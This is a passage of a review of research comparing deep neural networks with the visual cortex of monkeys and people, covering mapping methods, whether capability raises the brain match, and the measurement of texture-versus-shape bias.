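If a weighted sum is too flexible, researchers could require a stricter match, such as pairing each unit with one neuron. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing networks to brains with the same kind of mapping needed to turn one animal's responses into another's. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible.

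The definition guards against mappings that are too strict or too flexible. Real brains do not match neuron for neuron, so an overly strict mapping makes two healthy brains look different. If the mapping is too flexible, different brain areas look alike. A good mapping should make one animal's V1 look similar to another's V1 but different from V4.

Nobody can yet search through all possible functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of familiar methods. They first tested them on copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression between the same layer of two copies worked only moderately well, because each unit passes its summed input through a curve before sending it on. The sums were almost linearly related from copy to copy, but the curve made the outputs less so. Undoing the curve, applying a linear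 map and then reapplying the curve gave much better predictions and separated the layers better. An approximate version of this method also beat linear regression in recordings from 31 mice. In human fMRI, plain ridge regression did best, perhaps because a scan averages over too many neurons for the curve to show.

These results partly support the use of linear regression, since the stricter methods were worse at predicting the human data and at telling brain areas apart. Thobani and colleagues identified a different weakness, that researchers nearly always map from the network to the brain. If the network is to count as another animal, the mapping should work in both directions, as it does between two animals. They tested this on networks that differed in whether training had encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do. The networks predicted brain responses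 about equally well but differed strongly in how well brain responses predicted them, and those with a moderate amount of this spatial organisation were predicted best.

### Predicting the network from the brain

A layer can score high on neural predictivity even if many of its units resemble nothing in the brain. Reversing the regression to predict units from neurons reveals those units. If nine-tenths of a layer consisted of such units, the neurons could predict only the remaining tenth.

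Muzellec and Kar ran this test on macaque IT cortex in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025). According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of objects such as bears, faces, cars and dogs. For each network unit, they measured how well a weighted combination of IT neurons predicted its responses. Two monkeys' neurons predicted each other about equally well, but the networks predicted the neurons better than the neurons predicted the networks.

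Electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT cortex, so a unit that seems to have no counterpart may match neurons that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys partly addresses this concern, because it also relied on limited samples and still gave a symmetric result. However, Thobani and colleagues list the sampling of neurons as an unsolved problem for brain-to-network mapping.

Muzellec and Kar divide a network's units into "common" ones, which IT neurons can predict, and "unique" ones, which they cannot. The common units seem to matter more for recognition. In the related *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), the same researchers found that the units IT neurons predicted best were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how accurately people and macaques told objects apart. The proportion of common units varied with how the network was trained and how many dimensions its features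 had.

This result is more informative about shared concepts than any forward score. The networks had much of what monkeys use to recognise objects, but also a good deal that monkeys lack, and a network's final answer could depend on the extra part.

### The objection from controlled experiments

Better measures may not be enough if the images are the problem. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that deep networks had earned their reputation as the best models of human vision mainly by classifying photographs accurately and predicting people's mistakes and brain activity. But the image collections behind these results do not test which features produce the good predictions. A model that relies on a dog's fur can predict the response of a brain that relies on the dog's outline, because ordinary photographs show both.

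Psychologists separate such cues by changing one and holding the rest constant. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models of vision by whether they explain experiments of that kind. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, describes an example. People and a network classify figures made of several parts, and both appear to do equally well. The experimenter then keeps the parts but swaps their relation, so that what was above is now below. People change their answers, but the network doesn't, because it had learned to rely on the parts, which were enough to classify every figure in its training. Bowers and colleagues blame the shortage of such tests partly on peer review, which they think rewards findings of similarity.

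The journal published replies alongside the critics' article. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accepted that the networks had serious faults but argued that better data and learning algorithms would correct them. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) valued networks as a general framework because they can represent so much that researchers can use them to study the full range of human representations while still attending to individual psychological effects. Defenders of the public rankings complained that the critics had produced no better model.

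The complaint is fair if the question is which model is currently best, but it does not answer the objection, because the best available model can still rely on the wrong cues. Linsley and Serre's reply is more promising because anyone can test it by training networks differently and repeating the experiments.

Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that much of the networks' success in predicting IT cortex comes from processing the background of the picture. Feather and colleagues replied that IT neurons carry information about things other than an object's category, so a good model of IT cortex should carry it too. They seem to be right about IT cortex, but if so, part of a network's IT score can come from features that have little to do with how a person recognises a dog, which makes the score weaker evidence about concepts. The two sides are closer on controlled experiments than the tone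 of the debate suggests. Feather and colleagues regard such experiments as compatible with their own test, since the results can serve as the measure on which networks and individuals are compared.

### What a high score does establish

A high score on new images shows that a layer contains much of the information that drives a brain region's responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Many models don't score this well. In the study by Höfling and colleagues, 26 of the 47 models had learned various tasks from the same collection of indoor scenes, and they consistently scored below all the others. The scores were therefore useful for ruling out models, although they didn't show which of the leading models was best.

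The finding applies only to the kind of image that researchers tested. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a study of 38 models, points out that the images used to fit a model and the images used to test it usually come from the same domain, such as photographs of natural objects.

Accurate prediction also has practical uses. Seminar slides from EPFL (2025) cite two studies that used models to control brain activity. Bashivan, Kar and colleagues used a network to design images that would drive chosen neurons in monkeys, and Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to select sentences that raised or lowered activity in people's language areas. Control is a harder test than ordinary prediction because researchers must choose the stimulus before they see the response, but it still requires only accurate predictions. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a model that is a tool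 for predicting the cortex from one that explains how the cortex computes, and they think ordinary scores may be enough for the tool.

If a layer predicts IT cortex well, a later stage could probably use it to make many of the same distinctions as IT cortex, including the one between dogs and other animals. But a high score does not show whether the network relies on those distinctions when it labels an image "dog", because that depends on the weights after the scored layer, which neural predictivity does not measure.

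## Do more capable networks match the brain better?

Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that the better a network categorised objects, the better it predicted the responses of IT neurons. If that trend has continued, today's networks should match the brain far better than AlexNet did, and more capable ones should match it better still, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Researchers who have checked since 2025 disagree. Two teams report that the most accurate networks match monkey visual cortex less well than weaker networks do. A third team finds that the match has levelled off, and a fourth finds that it is still improving.

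### A decline above 70% accuracy

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used public Brain-Score results to plot each network's neural predictivity in IT cortex against its accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test photographs it labels correctly. Predictivity rose with accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above 70%, more accurate networks predicted IT cortex less well.

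People can submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, so researchers may not know how a given network was trained. The team therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library covering a decade of computer vision. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph. A year-long experiment had measured five people's accuracy on the same version. Of the networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range, and four, all from the EVA family, scored above it.

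Despite its higher accuracy, EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted IT cortex only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. As accuracy increased, the match to IT cortex improved up to a 2020 network called TResNet, then declined. Among networks less accurate than TResNet, larger training sets also went with a better match. Among the more accurate ones, nothing the team examined explained the differences in match, including the number of layers, the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and the variety of the training data.

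The brain data for this second comparison come from an experiment that *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) had already used to report a decline. Two monkeys each viewed 14 photographs while electrodes recorded from 95 neurons in parts of IT cortex that respond strongly to faces. Each monkey fixated many different points, which gave a map of how strongly the neurons responded to each part of a photograph. The maps are detailed, but 28 photographs and 95 neurons are a narrow basis for a claim about vision in general.

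### Which parts of the picture matter

Linsley and colleagues think that accurate networks have learned to use features that people don't use. Their evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a network to recognise an object by marking the parts of a photograph that identify it, such as a dog's face and ears. Players agreed closely on which parts to mark, and those parts helped people recognise the objects more than visually striking parts did.

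For each network, the researchers made a comparable map by calculating how much its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then correlated the two maps for each photograph. A network trained on adversarial examples matched people best, and its maps captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Networks more accurate than this one matched much less well. Some relied on backgrounds, or even on photographers' watermarks.

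This is more direct evidence about cues than a neural score is, but the two kinds of map measure slightly different things. Players marked what they believed was important, while the network's map shows its sensitivity to tiny changes. Training on adversarial examples alters that sensitivity, which may partly explain why such a network ranked first.

### Agreement about individual images

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) also reports a decline. Its measure uses only the information that separates one category from another, so it avoids some weaknesses of regression scores.

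Suppose a monkey's neurons and a network both distinguish cars from chairs perfectly. Some cars will still look more like chairs than others do, and which ones may differ between the monkey and the network. To measure how closely the two match, the researchers first compress the activity in each system to 25 combinations of neurons or units. They then find the direction in this space that best separates cars from chairs. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable. An image near one end is clearly a car, and an image near the middle is ambiguous. Finally, they correlate the monkey's decision variables with the network's across the cars alone, do the same for the chairs, and average the results over every pair of categories.

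Noise in the recordings would lower this correlation, so the team corrects for it by splitting each system's neurons or units into two halves:

corrected correlation = *r*_cross / √(*r*_A *r*_B)

Here *r*_A is the correlation between decision variables from the two halves of the monkey's neurons, *r*_B is the same for the network's units, and *r*_cross is the average correlation between decision variables from a half of the neurons and a half of the units. If *r*_A is 0.64, *r*_B is 1 and *r*_cross is 0.24, the corrected correlation is 0.24/0.8, or 0.30.

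Qian and colleagues used the V4 and IT recordings on which Brain-Score is based. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other, but at only 0.29 on average with those of 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Across those networks, similarity to the monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.70. The networks' accuracy ranged from 57% to 85%, and 36 of the 43 were above 70%, so most of the evidence comes from the range in which Linsley and colleagues found their decline. The correlation was −0.84 for a third monkey from a different experiment.

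More training data did not help. Thirteen networks trained on larger collections, some with hundreds of millions of images, averaged 0.24. Networks trained on adversarial examples averaged 0.27, although such networks had matched people's ClickMe maps best.

The decline is harder to interpret because the raw pixels of the images also correlated with the two monkeys, at 0.15 and 0.20. The silhouettes of these simple grey objects already do much to separate the categories. The average network therefore scored not much higher than the unprocessed images. If accurate networks discard more of this simple information, part of the decline may have little to do with how they recognise objects. The researchers also always used the network's last layer before its answer, which may be more specialised for ImageNet's labels in a highly accurate network. An earlier layer might have matched the monkeys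 better.

### A plateau across eight datasets

Networks in a public library differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects their match to the brain. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, used over 600 networks that vary in a controlled way. The same design might be trained many times, on anything from one image per category to all of ImageNet. The team compared the networks with eight datasets: three of recordings from monkey neurons, two of human fMRI scans, and three of human electrical or magnetic signals measured outside the head.

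In all eight, the match improved with training and then levelled off. The team described this with the curve

*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + 10^*λ*)^(−*α*)

where *S* is neural predictivity after correction for noise, and *X* is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. *E* is the level the curve approaches as *X* grows without limit. *A* sets how far below that level small networks start, and *α* sets how quickly the gap closes. The term 10^*λ* allows for a slow start, since some designs gain almost nothing from their first few images.

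An earlier version of the analysis shows how quickly the gains shrink. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) fitted *E* = 0.48, *A* = 0.55 and *α* = 0.16 to the average score for monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex, with *X* as the number of training operations divided by 10¹³ and no slow-start term. Each tenfold increase in computation closes about 31% of the remaining gap to the curve's upper limit. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the predicted score from 0.35 to 0.42, but another hundredfold increase raises it only to 0.45.

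Agreement with people about which objects are easy to confuse followed a different curve, 1 − 1.4*X*^(−0.06). Its limit is 1, so Gokce and Schrimpf predict that networks' behaviour will eventually match people's almost perfectly on this test. But the exponent is so small that, by this formula, a score of 0.9 would take more than 10³⁰ operations, far more than they used to train any network. They also warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested. The curve is much better evidence that behaviour was still improving when neural scores had nearly stopped rising than that agreement will become almost perfect.

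Training data mattered more than network size for matching the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times more computation is to train on about five times as many images with a network about twice as large. The content of the images mattered too. Networks trained on photographs of places matched the brain less well than predicted by the curve for general collections of objects, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

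A network's design mattered mainly when training data were scarce. Gokce and colleagues found that CORnet-S, the recurrent network modelled on the ventral stream, scored well after very little training. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have fewer built-in assumptions about images, started much lower. With more data the gaps narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Twelve larger networks outside the main collection, some trained on about two billion images, followed the same curves. Networks with equal scores may still work differently, as with Höfling and colleagues' tied models.

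### Can brain recordings raise the plateau?

If ordinary training stops making networks more like the brain, researchers can train them on brain recordings directly. Gokce and colleagues first fitted a regression to predict the recordings from a trained network's activations, then froze the regression's weights. Next, they adjusted the network to improve the regression's predictions, alternating between brain data and ImageNet photographs to preserve the network's ability to classify images.

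The gains were consistent but very small. In one vision transformer, the average score across the datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Convolutional networks gained little or nothing. Training on one dataset usually improved the score on others, even when one came from a scanner and another from electrodes, so the networks had learned something general about visual responses. When the team shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, scores dropped. The benefit also grew with the number of recordings, with no clear sign of levelling off. The networks' design therefore does not fix the plateau, but current brain datasets are too small to raise it much.

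Scores rose steadily when Gokce and colleagues gave the regression more pairs of images and brain responses to learn from, and this had a larger effect than anything else they varied. A more flexible mapping, which weighs different parts of the image and shares most of its weights across individuals, raised the score on the largest set of monkey recordings from 0.801 to 0.846 without any change to the network. So some of the networks' apparent limits come from how well researchers can map them to the brain.

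### A rise in 630 models

The most optimistic results come from *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI scans of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares similarities between images and needs no fitted weights. Each model's score was its average match to the best-matching 5% of brain regions, measured about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers.

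More capable models matched the brain more closely. Among vision models, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.53 with brain match, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation in brain match. Among language models, scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.89 with brain match and accounted for 79% of the variation.

The language models received only a one-sentence caption for each photograph, such as "A giraffe stands on a path surrounded by lush green vegetation", while the people in the scanner saw only the picture. A match means that the model represents two captions similarly when the brain responds similarly to the two scenes. Since a caption contains almost nothing about edges, colours or exact positions, the match must depend mostly on what the scene contains. This makes the match relevant to concepts, and better general language models match the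 brain more closely.

However, comparing the two correlations doesn't show that language brings a system closer to the brain than vision does. The inputs and performance tests differed, and the 36 language models came from a few families whose members share much of their design and training. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* describes the language result as "visual-semantic alignment rather than a direct cross-modal comparison".

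Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. A family of vision networks reached about 85% of its highest brain match after only 20% of training. In a family of language models, the match levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on language tests were only about halfway to their maximum. The 2025 paper suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance. The 2026 version makes a weaker claim, that brain match predicts later performance better than performance predicts later brain match. This pattern can appear even if neither causes the other, because a network might learn basic features of scenes first and harder skills afterwards. The brain match also seems to plateau, since the models kept improving long after it had stopped rising.

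### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| Study | Brain data | Networks | Measure | Result as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Monkey IT cortex | Hundreds, up to above-human accuracy | Regression | Rises to about 70% accuracy, then falls |
| Qian and colleagues | Monkey V4 and IT cortex | 43, with 57–85% accuracy | Agreement on decision variables | Falls |
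| Gokce and colleagues | Monkeys and people, eight datasets | Over 600, many barely trained | Regression | Rises, then levels off |
| Shen and colleagues | fMRI of four people | 594 vision and 36 language models | CKA | Rises |

The choice of networks explains much of the difference between these findings. On the same IT recordings that Qian and colleagues used, Gokce and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between ImageNet accuracy and neural predictivity. But their collection includes networks that were trained on one image per category and could hardly recognise anything. Almost any sensible measure would rank a competent network above those. When they kept only networks above 40% accuracy and averaged over all eight datasets, the correlation was still 0.67, though the trend was shallower. Many of these remaining networks were below 70% accuracy, the point at which Linsley and colleagues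 found that the trend reversed.

The measure also matters, because regression can ignore parts of a layer that don't help it predict neural responses. A network could keep everything that IT neurons represent, add new features that help it classify, and rely increasingly on the new ones. Its neural predictivity would stay the same while its decision variables became less like the monkey's. This fits Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks contain many units whose responses can't be predicted from IT neurons. It isn't the whole explanation, because Qian and colleagues also found a decline with a form of RSA that compares whole categories, while Gokce and colleagues found a weak rise with ordinary RSA in their wider range of networks.

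Shen and colleagues took their vision models from the same public library as Linsley and colleagues, and most of those models have accuracies between 60% and 90%. So the choice of networks can't easily explain why Shen's team found a rise and Linsley's found a fall. The difference in brain data is a more likely cause. Shen's team used scans of people who viewed thousands of varied scenes, while Linsley's used the responses of face-selective regions in two monkeys to 28 photographs. Because scans average over many neurons, a network may also score well on them by getting the broad groupings right, even if its finer distinctions are unlike the brain's.

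The two teams also summarised their data differently. Shen and colleagues used every model, whereas Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the networks that matched the brain best at each level of accuracy. The best of a hundred networks will usually match the brain better than the best of four, even if the two groups are equally good on average. Only four networks were above human accuracy, so the trend is uncertain in that range.

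Finally, the axes of the graphs can mislead. Gokce and colleagues put computation on the horizontal axis, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, so a flat line there means that huge investments bring small gains. It is compatible with a positive correlation between brain match and accuracy, because accuracy also improves slowly at that end. Shen and colleagues put the brain match on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical. For vision models, their best-fitting curve was

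accuracy = 1.18 + 0.12 ln(brain match)

which they describe as showing diminishing returns in brain match as performance improves. The formula implies the opposite. Doubling the match from 0.02 to 0.04 goes with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy, and so does doubling it again to 0.08, so the second 8 points come with twice as large an increase in the match. With data this scattered, a curve that predicts accuracy from brain match is a poor guide to the reverse, and it doesn't show whether the match is levelling off or speeding up.

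ImageNet accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability. A network can become more accurate by associating certain watermarks with certain labels, without learning anything about the objects. Linsley and colleagues checked this partly by using harder versions of the test, and the trend reversed on those too.

The best-supported conclusion is that networks become much more like the visual cortex as they go from poor to competent, but that further gains in accuracy increase this similarity only a little, as measured by the usual regression scores. The evidence that similarity declines is stronger for the cues networks use than for the information they contain.

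### What a plateau would mean for more capable systems

A plateau in neural predictivity could have several causes, with different implications for AI. It may partly reflect a limit of the test. In the study by Höfling and colleagues, the best models had already matched the person-to-person score under regression, so a better model may have little room to score higher. A much more capable system could then get the same score whether its concepts were closer to ours or further from them.

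The plateau may also be due to what the networks learn from. Gokce and colleagues trained most of their networks to label still photographs. They also tested V-JEPA 2, which learns from video, and a small version of Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text. But the overall scores of both models were close to those of an ordinary classifier trained further on adversarial examples. Qwen3-VL did best on the fMRI and magnetic recordings, and the adversarially trained classifier did best on the recordings from monkey neurons. Richer training therefore seems to change which parts of the brain a network resembles more than it raises the overall score. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor this version of Qwen3-VL was among the largest models in existence, so the comparison doesn't show what far more training would do.

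The plateau may instead be real, and capable networks may settle on features that only partly overlap with the brain's. This would count against the strongest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it would not mean that networks lose the groupings they already share with us. The mismatch might not be a fault, since a monkey has no reason to tell a hundred breeds of dog apart, and a network that can should differ from monkey IT cortex somewhere. Qian and colleagues make the related point that the objects in these experiments may not matter to monkeys as they do to people.

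Two trends together are more worrying than the plateau itself for anyone hoping that AI will share human concepts. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks' mistakes on ordinary test images kept becoming more like people's after the networks' match to the brain had almost stopped improving. The ClickMe results suggest that the most accurate networks rely on different parts of the picture than people do. If both trends continue, more capable systems will agree with people more often on familiar cases, and it will be harder to notice that they are using different cues.

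## Do networks rely on texture where people use shape?

Researchers use images whose shape and texture suggest different answers to test whether a network recognises a dog by its outline or by its fur. In the first large experiment of this kind, networks mostly relied on texture and people on shape. Some later networks have scored much like people on these images, but the score has turned out to be a poor measure of how well a network handles shape.

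### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object, such as a crowd of bottles. They then used style transfer to combine object photographs with texture pictures, keeping the layout of the object but giving it the surface patterns of the texture. One of the resulting images showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, but the score leaves out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

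Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They then clicked one of 16 icons to show which object they had seen. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images, and the team grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified every source picture, so a network that missed the cat in a combined image had recognised that cat in the original photograph.

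The team summarised the answers with a score called shape bias:

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

Here *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts towards *n*ₛ, "elephant" counts towards *n*ₜ, and "car" counts towards neither. If a network's answers match the shape in 20 images out of 100, the texture in 60 and neither in 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%.

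People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Convolutional networks can therefore predict activity in the ventral stream well without using the same cues as people.

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but this may be because they had never trained on pictures like these. Geirhos and colleagues gave more weight to cue-conflict images because those look more like photographs.

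### Why ImageNet training favours texture

One explanation is that a network can do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show a whole dog, a BagNet's top five answers included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When trained on these images, a BagNet reached only 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0% and had a shape bias of 81%. The design of ResNet-50 therefore allows it to learn shape when texture doesn't indicate the label.

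Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion another way. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

Hermann and colleagues then looked for features of ordinary training that encourage networks to use texture, and found that random cropping was one. To get more variety from each photograph, training programs usually cut out a random part, sometimes only 8% of the area, and enlarge it to full size. A small crop of a dog may show fur but no outline. Training ResNet-50 on the centre of each photograph instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

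Distorting the colours of some training images, blurring them or adding noise also helped, presumably because it made texture less reliable. A ResNet-50 trained with all three distortions, larger crops and a longer schedule had a shape bias of 62.2%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Texture is useful on ImageNet, where many labels are breeds of dog with similar outlines. Researchers have since found other ways to raise shape bias, such as imitating the development of an infant's vision.

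The training objective and the network's design had smaller effects on texture bias. Even networks designed to resemble the visual system were about as texture-biased as ordinary ones. Hermann and colleagues also extracted more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. This is direct evidence that a layer can contain a cue the network hardly uses.

The texture bias of these early networks therefore shows more about ImageNet and the usual ways of training on it than about what any capable learner would find in the world. It is weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis unless it persists in networks with much more varied training.

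### Very large networks and image generators

The texture bias shrank considerably in 2023. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer, on about four billion images and then on ImageNet. One version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any vision model at the time.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, got still higher scores from programs that generate pictures from text. To classify an image with a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise, they added random noise to the image and had the model restore it using the prompt "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this with "cat" and every other category. The answer was the category *y* with the smallest average value of

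*w*‖*x* − *x̂*(*y*)‖²

where *x* is the original image, *x̂*(*y*) is the restored image for category *y*, and *w* is a weight that is larger when there is less noise. If the prompt "dog" gives the most faithful restoration, the system's answer is "dog".

Two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, scored 99% and 93%. Parti, which builds images piece by piece, scored 92%. All three were within the range of individual people, 92% to 99%.

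Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise was responsible, since it obscures fine texture before it obscures broad shape. Training a ResNet-50 on images with similar noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding noise during testing as well raised the bias to 78%, but reduced the network's accuracy on a collection of distorted and unusual images from 57% to 43%. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti is not a diffusion model. Imagen used images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which must have removed some texture, but Stable Diffusion used 512 by 512 and still had a shape bias of 93%.

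These systems had a human-level shape bias but still did not recognise objects as people do. Jaini and colleagues measured whether people and models made mistakes on the same images, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Imagen scored highest of the models, at 0.31, well below the agreement between people. All three generators were also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that the balance between shape and texture answers varied strongly from one object to another, which an average can hide.

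The wording of the categories can greatly change a network's measured shape bias. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Using the same network and cue-conflict images, Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% with one description per category and 57% with 80 descriptions per category. Accuracy on the unusual images rose from 55% to 71% with the additional descriptions.

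*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On multiple-choice questions, these models had shape biases of about 53% to 74%. Most scored higher than CLIP, although many used CLIP as their visual component. Changing only the prompt could move the score as low as 49% or as high as 72%.

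| System | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| VGG-16 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, usual training | 20–22% |
| ResNet-50, larger crops and distorted images | 62% |
| Vision-language models, 2024 study | 53–74% |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions or one | 57% or 80% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Parti, Stable Diffusion and Imagen | 92%, 93% and 99% |

### Problems with the images

These scores all come from the same small set of images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the set's 160 shapes and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations, but it uses only 1,280, and some source pictures appear more often than others. Its results for cat texture depend on just three pictures.

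Many of the textures are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues recruited 88 people and asked them to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. Some of the original participants may therefore have answered "cat" because they couldn't tell that the skin belonged to an elephant, rather than because they preferred shape. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

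Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three further problems. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so texture occupies more of the picture than the object does. The icons people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged those who were unsure to answer by shape.

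The background has a large effect on measured shape bias. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture around the object and left the object itself unchanged. Across 86 networks, accuracy-adjusted shape bias rose consistently and substantially, by about as much as it does from training on repainted photographs. The networks hadn't changed, so a measure of how well they use shape should have stayed about the same.

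### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. It rarely recognises either, but its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%.

A shape-bias score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture. In one experiment by Hermann and colleagues, training with an edge-detecting filter raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%. The share of images for which it named the shape rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while the share for texture fell from 48.4% to 38.9%. Their best combination of distortions, by contrast, raised the share for shape to 38.3%. Some reported gains in shape bias therefore reflect better shape recognition, but you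 can't identify them from the score alone.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the scoring allows. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit", followed by "cat" and "dog". If the scoring allows only cats and dogs, the answer counts as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when every ImageNet label was available. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels. One argument for the restriction is that people also had only 16 categories to choose from.

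Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows each cue separately, with ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Human agreement rises to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. The score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of answers. For example, a network that ranks "hourglass" second for an image of an hourglass scores 1/2 on that image.

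On this test, texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the old images. Versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, favoured shape. The images are clearly better, but the test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, and no longer which cue decides its answer when the two conflict. The balance between the scores must also depend on which 20 categories the researchers chose. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether it matched their expectations about different training methods, which is weaker support than an independent check would provide.

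### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

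| | Large pieces shuffled | Small pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP's results nearly matched people's.

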